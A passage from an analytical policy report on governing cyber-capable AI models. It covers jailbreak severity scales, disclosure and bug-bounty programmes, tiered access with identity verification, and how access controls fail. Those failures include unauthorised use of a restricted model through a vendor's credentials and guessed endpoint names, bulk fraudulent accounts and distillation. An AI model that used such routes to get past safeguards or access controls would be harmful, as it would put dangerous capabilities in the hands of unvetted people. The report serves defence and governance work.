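| Breadth | Low, since it unlocked one kind of behaviour | Moderate, since it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Moderate, since most of the output was flaws rather than attacks | High, since it took little skill with AI models |
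| Discoverability | Low, if Amazon kept it confidential | High, since others could easily have hit on the same wording |

If Anthropic's score for capability gain, the top row, is right, scoring stops there. If the sceptic is right and that score should be even one point higher, the other three axes also count, and two of them may be close to their maximum. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the rating by more than one level.

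Anthropic's draft measures capability gain by what "a single successful jailbreak" gives an attacker, which favours Anthropic's own reading. But a government deciding whether to suspend a model also needs to know what the next use of the technique might yield. Anthropic or CAISI could test this by trying the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If it didn't help find any of them, the case for scoring the capability gain as zero would be strong.

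### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the framework.

The Forum kept the four axes, renaming three, and kept the comparison with what attackers can already get. It uses capability gain and scope to measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery to measure likelihood. Each axis gets a score from 0 to 3, and the combined rating runs from low to critical. Capability gain again limits how much the other scores can affect the rating.

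| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0, as reported by Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Lowest score for breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on one action or target and can't be adapted |
| Lowest score for discovery | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | Very high computing costs, privileged access or special infrastructure |

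The new top score for capability gain significantly changes the basis of comparison. Anthropic compares the output with what human experts can do, while the Forum compares it with what the same model can do without safeguards. The Forum's measure is easier to apply, since a developer can run the model with its safeguards off and see how much of that performance the jailbreak recovers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on CyberGym in much this way. But a jailbreak could recover all of a mediocre model's performance and still give attackers nothing they don't already have. The Forum's separate comparison with existing tools should keep the score low in such a case, provided assessors make it before they look at how much performance the jailbreak recovered.

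Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already sell this service, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do the same adds nothing. The jailbreak would score higher if the model did this better than any service for sale.

The Forum also says that a zero means the developer should deal with the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security practice, not that the jailbreak is harmless. The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

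Both scales rate a technique without considering where someone uses it. Business Standard reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or actions the model triggers automatically. The same jailbreak would matter far more in an agent that holds a company's passwords than in a chatbot with no tools. A security team would have to judge the effect of the setting itself, much as it already does with CVSS scores.

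### Developers that grade their own failures

Anthropic called the Amazon bypass minor while the government was keeping its product off the market, so it had an obvious interest in the bypass being judged minor. Barton-Cooper, an independent researcher who finds jailbreaks, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describe a more general problem. Developers often grade reports by criteria they don't publish, and a finding that one company treats as top severity might barely interest another. Companies also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, but Gleave says that even so, they contest its severity ratings and set the timetable for fixes on their own.

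Liability may make this worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. If so, a company has an incentive to give a low rating or not reply at all, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no case in which this demonstrably happened.

Anthropic's ban on lowering the calculated level gives only limited protection. It applies after someone has scored the four axes, so it doesn't prevent a low score on capability gain. Whoever assigns that score also decides which other models to compare and how much effort to put into testing them. A published scale still lets outsiders see which judgement they disagree with, as the Amazon example shows.

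Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's grade. The company's leadership would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and overrides would appear in published statistics. This is sensible because a company could still act quickly on its own judgement, but habitual undergrading would become visible. FAR.AI might well get work from such a system, which is a reason to have several organisations do the grading.

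Government grading could solve the conflict of interest, but it wouldn't make the grades any easier to check. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process to assess the capabilities of leading models. Semafor's *View* says the White House discussed its framework for judging cyber risk with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. Semafor's columnist thinks there isn't much to hide yet, and that some of what officials learn would be worth keeping private for national defence. National defence may justify keeping test results private, but it is a weaker reason to hide the criteria, because a company can't prepare for another suspension if it doesn't know what would trigger one.

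### Ratings that fall as rivals improve

A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and stays the same when better hacking tools appear. A jailbreak's rating on either of the new scales can fall when a competitor releases a stronger model, even if no one has fixed anything. Tom's Hardware points out that a rating of zero in 2028 won't mean the same thing as it did in 2026.

This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first. Blocking something that attackers can download wastes engineers' time and probably blocks some defenders as well. But the ratings would be a misleading measure of overall danger. If every leading model could take over a corporate network and had weak guardrails, each developer could truthfully report that jailbreaks of its own model added little.

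By contrast, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival scoring system, rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects, which it calls the "blast radius". If one technique unlocked ten equally capable models, 0DIN's scale would rate it as more severe for that reason, whereas on Anthropic's scale each developer could cite the other nine models as evidence that its own adds nothing, and the technique could score zero on all ten.

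Anthropic's draft could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with help that attackers could get without a jailbreak, or from tools that nobody can withdraw. Kimi K2.7 would count, since its weights are already public. A competitor's hosted model would count only for the help it gives with its guardrails working. A company would then not benefit from its rivals' weak safeguards, and Amazon's finding would probably still score zero, because Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws.

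Any rating would also need a date and a list of the models used for comparison. Without them, a hospital that read "CJS-0" a year later couldn't tell whether the jailbreak had always been trivial or became trivial only after other models gained similar capabilities.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer can grade and fix only the jailbreaks it hears about. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Both run bug bounties that pay outsiders who find flaws related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. To take part, a researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need the company's consent before publishing anything. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

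Some secrecy is justified because attackers can use a jailbreak that is published before it is fixed. The older custom in cybersecurity was an embargo of a few months, during which the finder could still privately tell others who were affected. The AI companies' NDAs have no end date, and it's unclear whether they let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

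After the suspension, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The timing supports their explanation, but there is also a case for stricter secrecy about biological weapons, because a published answer can't be patched.

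The cyber programme pays researchers nothing. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would cost more than $14,200, based on FAR.AI's failed search for one. An independent researcher who wanted to help would have to bear that cost, while a criminal buyer might pay for the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that researchers may sell their findings on the black market if they have no well-paid legitimate channel.

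Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI's safety address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them. Anthropic's response to Amazon's finding is evidence against this, because the company trained a classifier for a specific technique in under three weeks, though with more false alarms.

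Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently, alert every affected developer and government body at once, and publish how long repairs take. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into that centre's process. Companies have started to exchange information under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page dates to March 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use that agreement.

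A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It also might not have prevented the June suspension. An embargo can give a developer time to repair a weakness before the public hears of it, but the government would still have heard about Amazon's finding and could have acted before the repair was ready.

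## Access tiers and identity verification

Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. A developer can apply different rules to different customers only if it knows who they are.

Access tiers let a developer decide what to allow based on who the user is, instead of guessing the purpose of each request. The developer checks users' identities and asks what work they do. Users who pass get fewer refusals or a more capable model, and everyone else gets the public version with its guardrails.

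### From structured access to differential access

*Structured Access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, described a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it secret, before today's cyber-capable models existed. The developer lets people use the model without giving them a copy, restricts what they may do with it, and prevents them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it. Like any access control, this works for hosted models but not for open-weight ones.

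Under structured access, a developer has to decide whom to let in, and one way to do so comes from banking. Banks must verify their customers' identities, a duty called know your customer (KYC), so that criminals can't move money under invented names. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced models. Their proposal was aimed at people who build models, but a developer can run the same kind of check on people who use them.

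The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied this thinking to cyber in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). It called its strategy differential access and described three increasingly strict approaches: promote access, manage access, and deny by default. Even under the strictest approach, it wanted some defenders to have the capability, so that they could prepare for attackers who would later get something similar. Unlike a guardrail, which succeeds if attackers get less help, differential access can succeed even when attackers get more, as long as defenders gain more than they do.

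### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the programme as a way to reduce the friction that restrictions had caused for honest security work. It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they need a paid plan and two secure ways to sign in, at least one of which must be a physical security key. This is a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy off it. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) says applicants then prove their identity with a photo of a government document, which a company called Persona processes. OpenAI makes the final decision and turns down anyone under 18.

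The document ties the account to a legal person, and the key makes it hard for a thief to take over the account, since a stolen password is no longer enough. Neither prevents a verified person from doing harm or from lending the key to someone who will.

Organisations go through more steps, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out:

1. An administrator submits a form about the organisation and its security work.
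2. Persona carries out a "know your business" check, the company equivalent of KYC.
3. OpenAI does its own checks of eligibility and suitability, and decides separately on Blue and Red.
4. The organisation's owner switches access on for particular staff or internal projects. It is off until then, even after approval.
5. For Red, the organisation must also route its staff through single sign-on, a central login that it controls.

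The most capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval beyond Red. By default, OpenAI also accepts automated requests to the model only from an agreed list of internet addresses, so a stolen access key wouldn't work from a thief's own machine.

An identity check establishes who a user is, but not what they are targeting or whether the target's owner has agreed to a test. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it needed to be surer of users' identity, their targets and their permission to test them before it could safely widen access. For the targets and the permission, it relies largely on customers' written promises and its own later monitoring.

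The check on individuals can also be quite limited. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a robotics executive who pursues security as a hobby, told TechCrunch he only had to upload a photo of his driving licence. A licence shows that someone of that name exists, but not whether they work in cyber defence.

### What each tier unlocks

The February pilot mostly made OpenAI's ordinary models easier for verified people to use, and a separate invitation-only programme served teams that needed more access. In April, OpenAI set out to expand the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. Customers in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse less. It could also analyse compiled software, the form in which most programs reach their users, without the source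 code. This helps people who study malware, because criminals don't publish their source code.

In May, OpenAI demonstrated three levels of access to GPT-5.5, using a published flaw in the web software React. The public version would not write a working exploit to check a repair. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to use it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, set up the live attack too. OpenAI's example request included no evidence that the target's owner had agreed, but at that level OpenAI had already made its judgement when it approved the customer.

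At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer hacking requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that an update in June scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. After the update, customers in the top tier got a somewhat more capable model as well as fewer refusals.

OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August. Blue was for most defensive work, on general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that OpenAI places around them for the public. Red added specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results of an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login:

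| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all of its refusals on this test must come from its training. That is why OpenAI had to train a different model for Red customers instead of just turning off the filters.

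The test is a poor guide to how useful Blue is, because it consists of the offensive work that OpenAI intends for Red. OpenAI gives no such figures for malware analysis or incident response, the work most Blue customers need. The company also measured how often the models responded to a request, and a response may contain an exploit that doesn't work.

One OpenAI example shows how far the company has shifted from judging requests to judging customers. OpenAI asked each model for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts a browser's saved cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it. Both penetration testers and criminals who steal accounts use such tools. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities it would still block for trusted users. The example is consistent with that policy only if a verified customer's request for the tool doesn't count as theft,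 which the model has no way to verify.

GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol on one test of turning known flaws into working exploits. But on a harder exploit test, Sol did best within the usual limit of 300 turns. Sol was also better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter reports. The main benefit of Red in August was therefore fewer refusals.

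GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol had developed 166 with the same testing system. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) also reported that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cyber capability, a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber.

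OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a researcher sets. In tests without special instructions, it avoided exploiting services outside the agreed scope 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This should prevent accidents, such as a test of one company's server that spreads to a supplier's. But the customer defines the scope, so if the customer lies about having permission, the model can stay within scope and still help commit a crime.

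By the end of November, according to OpenAI, the tiers worked as follows for some of its main models:

| Model | Public | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

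As an exception, Blue users can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra if their organisation is approved for Red. A verified researcher who works alone can't get them on either Astra model, so identity verification doesn't reduce that person's refusals on OpenAI's strongest general models. OpenAI says it is working on bringing reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Fernholz reports that Justicz thinks OpenAI has "nerfed" the tier, and the table gives his view some support, at least for the newest models.

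### Where the developer cannot see

A developer that lets in customers it can't fully check needs to see what they do afterwards, but many businesses don't want to be monitored. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider deletes a customer's requests and the model's answers instead of logging them. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit such customers' access to permissive models. It had the same concern about people who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about the user and their purpose.

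OpenAI could still run automated checks without keeping data, but OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that those checks judged each interaction alone, so they could miss an attack split across several conversations.

Anthropic dealt with this by requiring 30 days' data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic admitted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but considered it essential for catching such attacks. It has since softened the rule for eligible businesses and plans to let them keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud companies.

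In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. An automated system looks for patterns across related conversations, on computers the customer controls or in storage that only the customer can decrypt. It then sends OpenAI a narrow warning without the text of the conversations. OpenAI generally requires this for GPT-6 Cyber projects that use zero retention.

The arrangement protects a bank's secrets better than a log at OpenAI would, but it makes a warning harder to investigate. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversations, so they may have to ask the suspected customer for an explanation. The system must also work when a dishonest customer controls the machine it runs on. OpenAI had not published the technical details when it previewed the system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so outsiders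 couldn't judge how well it would resist tampering.

Resale also makes it harder for OpenAI to know who is using its models. Approved customers may normally use Daybreak only for their own internal work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an exception for approved partners, which can use Blue or Red models in security products and managed services that they sell. These products and services could reach a town council that would never pass OpenAI's checks for Red, or never think of applying. OpenAI then has to trust the partner to know its own customers.

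### One underlying model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic separates its customers by putting different safeguards around the same model, which it offers as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An organisation that moves from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 gets easier access to skills the model already had. OpenAI's Cyber models, by contrast, have had extra training, so they differ from its public models in what they can do as well as in what they refuse.

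This matters when a guardrail fails. Someone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos 5, but bypassing GPT-5.6 Sol's would still give them a model without the additional training that went into GPT-5.6-Cyber. In August that training made little difference, since Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on some tests. The difference may be larger now, because GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a benchmark of web penetration testing, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Even so, Astra without its cyber safeguards was able to take over AISI's hardened test network, so restricting access to the specialised model withholds only the last increment of capability.

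Anthropic's method is simpler in some respects, because the company doesn't have to train and test a second model and can in principle give a customer more access by changing the safeguards around the first. But it leaves a wide gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A five-person penetration testing firm that isn't among the organisations trusted with Mythos 5 would get little help from Fable 5, which is meant to block penetration testing, the firm's main business. Anthropic does verify some security workers individually, through a programme called CVP, so it has the beginnings of a middle tier. OpenAI already has a middle tier, called Blue, but it doesn't include the company's best models.

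### What identity adds to a filter

A filter works better when a blocked attacker can't simply start again. Suppose that each disguised harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through, and that the developer closes an account after five attempts. Assume also that the attempts are independent, so the chance stays at 1% whatever happened before. Then:

chance that one account succeeds = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

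average number of accounts needed = 1 / 0.049 ≈ 20

If accounts are free, 20 of them cost the attacker almost nothing, and closing them achieves very little. If each account needs a false identity that costs $200, the average bill is about $4,100. The general formula is:

average cost = c / [ 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ ]

Here c is the price of an identity, q is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and k is the number of attempts before the account closes. The prices and rates below are invented, like those above:

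| Chance per attempt | Attempts before closure | Accounts needed | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 2.5 | about $500 |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | about $4,100 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | $20,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 200 | about $40,000 |

Making the filter ten times better, or identities ten times harder to fake, would each raise the attacker's cost about tenfold. Closing accounts sooner also helps, but it locks out more honest users. If the filter wrongly blocked 2% of a defender's requests and the developer closed accounts at the first block, the defender would lose the account after 50 requests on average. Closing accounts at the fifth block would raise that to 250.

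Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from each block, so a skilled attacker would need fewer than 20 accounts, and a jailbreak that works once may work on the next account without extra effort. But a developer that notices the same payment card or the same unusual wording on several accounts can close them together.

A cost of a few thousand dollars could stop someone like the careless attacker whom OALABS identified from his CV, though not a state or an organised gang. If he had been unable or unwilling to buy false papers, he would have had only one account, in his own name. Using the numbers above, he would have had a 4.9% chance of success and left a record that led the police to him.

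The calculation assumes, however, that the filter stays in place after the identity check, whereas access tiers remove part of it for people who pass. An attacker who wanted only the help that Blue unlocks might spend $200 on a single false identity instead of $4,100 on 20 accounts. A tier with a weak check can therefore make an attack cheaper, even though checking everyone's identity makes it more expensive when the filter stays in place. The check for a tier has to be harder to pass than the guardrails it replaces, or the monitoring behind it has to make up the difference. Asking for a photo of a driving licence probably isn't a strong enough check by itself, so OpenAI has good reason to ask much more of organisations that want Red.

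### How wide the verified circle should be

In April 2026, OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automated decisions wherever possible. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. At the time, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely.

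The right number of users depends partly on what they would do with the model. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, a single patch can protect everyone who installs it, so 40 well-chosen organisations could help protect many people who never use the model. But those organisations can't check the settings on a hospital's servers or review its logs after a break-in. For that work, the hospital needs access to a capable model, or a contractor who has it.

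Giving more people access can also uncover flaws that a small group would miss. Justicz asked GPT-5.6 Sol to examine some code in which he had once found a bug and look for others at least as bad. Within two hours he had a severe vulnerability that could let an attacker take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers issued a patch. He wouldn't have had the model if access had been limited to large organisations. But his discovery should also worry OpenAI, because someone with a valid licence and worse intentions could have found the same vulnerability.

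Simple arithmetic supports Anthropic's side. Suppose each member of a programme has a 0.1% chance per year of abusing its access or letting someone else get it. With 40 members, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 3.9%. With 3,000, it is 95%. The real difference is smaller, because an organisation with thousands of staff is a bigger risk than one person. Unauthorised people also did use Mythos Preview. A failure in a wide programme may do less damage if most members have only a lower tier of access. That is the strongest argument for several tiers, with few people at the top and many at the bottom.

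The two companies' practices were always more alike than their statements suggest. Willison noted in April that OpenAI required an additional application form for its best security tools, which didn't feel very different to him from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The difference has since shrunk further, as OpenAI now offers its strongest cyber model only to selected organisations, and individuals can no longer apply for Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* still links to a form for joining Daybreak, and the company says it wants to bring in independent researchers and organisations of every size. But it has tightened access to its top tier as its models have become more dangerous, much as *Asymmetry by Design* recommended.

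Identity checks also require applicants to give a government document to a company they didn't choose, and they may get nothing in return. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer described passing Persona's check in August 2025, before Trusted Access existed, and then being refused by OpenAI without a reason. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher later reported the same experience with Trusted Access, and said Anthropic's CVP had admitted them instantly.

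Forum complaints don't show how common such refusals are, but OpenAI has confirmed one serious failure. It removed Blue access from some individuals because of an error in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) records a complaint from a user who reapplied and was found ineligible. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it, which is hard to reconcile with the clear and objective criteria OpenAI promised in April. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed explanation would help fraudsters, but giving applicants a right of appeal to a person would not help them commit fraud.

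O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts over the open-source projects they rely on, which cannot. He is partly right. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access, but single sign-on and a business check are much easier for a bank than for three volunteers who maintain a code library. Such volunteers also have to deal with the flaws that other people find using AI models.

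OpenAI has given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. OpenAI also sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A patch can be more useful to a volunteer than access to the model, because someone else has already done most of the work of finding and fixing the flaw. But this approach lets OpenAI decide which projects get attention first.

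People outside the United States have even less certainty. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region and that it can't approve accounts in regions without it. A hospital in an excluded region can use the programme's patches, but it can't get the reduced refusals that would help it investigate its own break-in. Governments may be able to negotiate access. The European Commission was discussing it with OpenAI, which had approached the Commission first, according to a report carried by longform.social. Even such an agreement might not be dependable, since Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to both of its strongest models overnight in June, regardless of the checks they had passed.

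## How access controls fail

A customer who passes a developer's checks receives a login, an access key or an account on a partner's system, and other people can use any of these. Vetting customers therefore protects a restricted model only if the controls that come afterwards also work. Together they form a chain with six links:

| Link | What it should ensure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Customers are who they claim to be | False papers, or a real person with bad intentions |
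| Credential | Only the approved person uses the login or key | Sharing, resale or theft |
| Partner | Other companies that handle the model follow the developer's rules | Permissions that are too broad for a contractor's staff |
| Endpoint (the network address where a model takes requests) | It serves only people with permission for that model | It accepts a credential meant for something else |
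| Use | Someone notices misuse and stops it | Nobody checks, or the misuse looks ordinary |
| Model weights | The model stays on servers the developer controls | Theft of the weights, or copying of the model's abilities from its answers |

An outsider usually has to get past several controls to use a restricted model on its developer's servers, but someone who steals the model's weights can bypass the other controls.

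### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to Project Glasswing's dozen launch partners and about 40 other members. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since launch day. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), so its basic claim to have had access is fairly credible.

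Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Jungco notes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that it was unclear which vendor was involved.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how the group got in, which relies on a source on the group's side. The source already had permission to use some of Anthropic's models because of contract work evaluating them. The group then guessed where Mythos Preview was located from the way Anthropic had named the locations of earlier models. It had learned this naming pattern from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models.

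If that account is right, checking the contractor's identity would not have helped, because the contractor was a real person with a valid credential. Permission to use some of Anthropic's models apparently also gave access to one the contractor was not allowed to use. A hard-to-guess address can't make up for this, since anyone who learns it can pass it on. The Next Web describes the incident as a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. But the source also claimed access to several other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that the permissions were too broad in general.

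The source said the group had sent Mythos Preview no cybersecurity requests and had used it for tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. Only Anthropic's or the vendor's logs could confirm this. These tasks would have made the group hard to catch with a filter for harmful content, but a check on who was using the model could still have found the group.

Anthropic apparently had no such check, or did not act on it in time. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group still had access when the story came out. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), says that if the model were as dangerous as Anthropic implied, the lack of excellent detection would be "wildly irresponsible". He takes this as a sign that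 Anthropic restricted the model more for lack of computing capacity than for security. His criticism of the monitoring is fair, but his conclusion about the motive doesn't follow, because a company can believe a model is dangerous and still guard it badly.

VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had revoked the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

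David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. That is plausible even if each person is very reliable. If 5,000 people each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39%. Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations by late May, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. The incident isn't evidence of that, but it suggests that a state might not have needed much skill to get in.

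Ordinary controls would have addressed the failure. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, recommends that companies give contractors only the access their work requires (least privilege). He also recommends strong sign-in, isolation of preview systems, detailed logs and regular audits of contractors' permissions. Least privilege matters most here, because it would have prevented a valid credential from giving access to the wrong model. Strong sign-in would have helped only if the contractor had passed a login to the others. After the Mercor breach, Anthropic could also have assumed that outsiders knew its naming pattern and checked what they could reach with it.

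### Shared, stolen and fraudulent accounts

The wrong person can gain access by borrowing or stealing someone else's account, or by buying access from a reseller who has opened many accounts. The developer then sees what appears to be a legitimate customer. Physical security keys help protect people's logins, but software that calls a model automatically usually signs in with an API key, a string of characters that can be copied by anyone who sees it.

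The best-documented cases involve accounts opened in bulk to copy a model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). That campaign allegedly involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June.

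These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. If they are correct, such a campaign is hard to catch by reviewing accounts one at a time. By the Alibaba figures, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. The developer can see the pattern only by connecting the accounts, for example through shared payment details or similar requests.

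Requiring verified identities would make this more expensive. If each false identity cost $200, the invented price used earlier, 25,000 accounts would cost $5 million. A large technology company could afford that, but it would also have to find 25,000 usable identities. If it used fewer accounts, each would have to send more requests and would be easier to notice.

Resellers make the real user harder to trace. *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs* (Kim, 2026) mentions a proxy network, a service that passes on other people's requests, among the operators in the February case. Closing one of the network's accounts may not stop the people using that account, because the network can move them to another.

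### Copying abilities from a model's answers

Both accusations concerned distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of requests to one model and trains another on the answers. Each exchange can be harmless in itself, so a guardrail that blocks dangerous answers does little to stop someone from copying a model's general skill at programming or planning, which is also useful in cyberattacks.

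Someone can train a new model on a guarded model's answers, a process called distillation, and leave out the refusals. They may also publish the weights, which puts the copy beyond the original developer's control.

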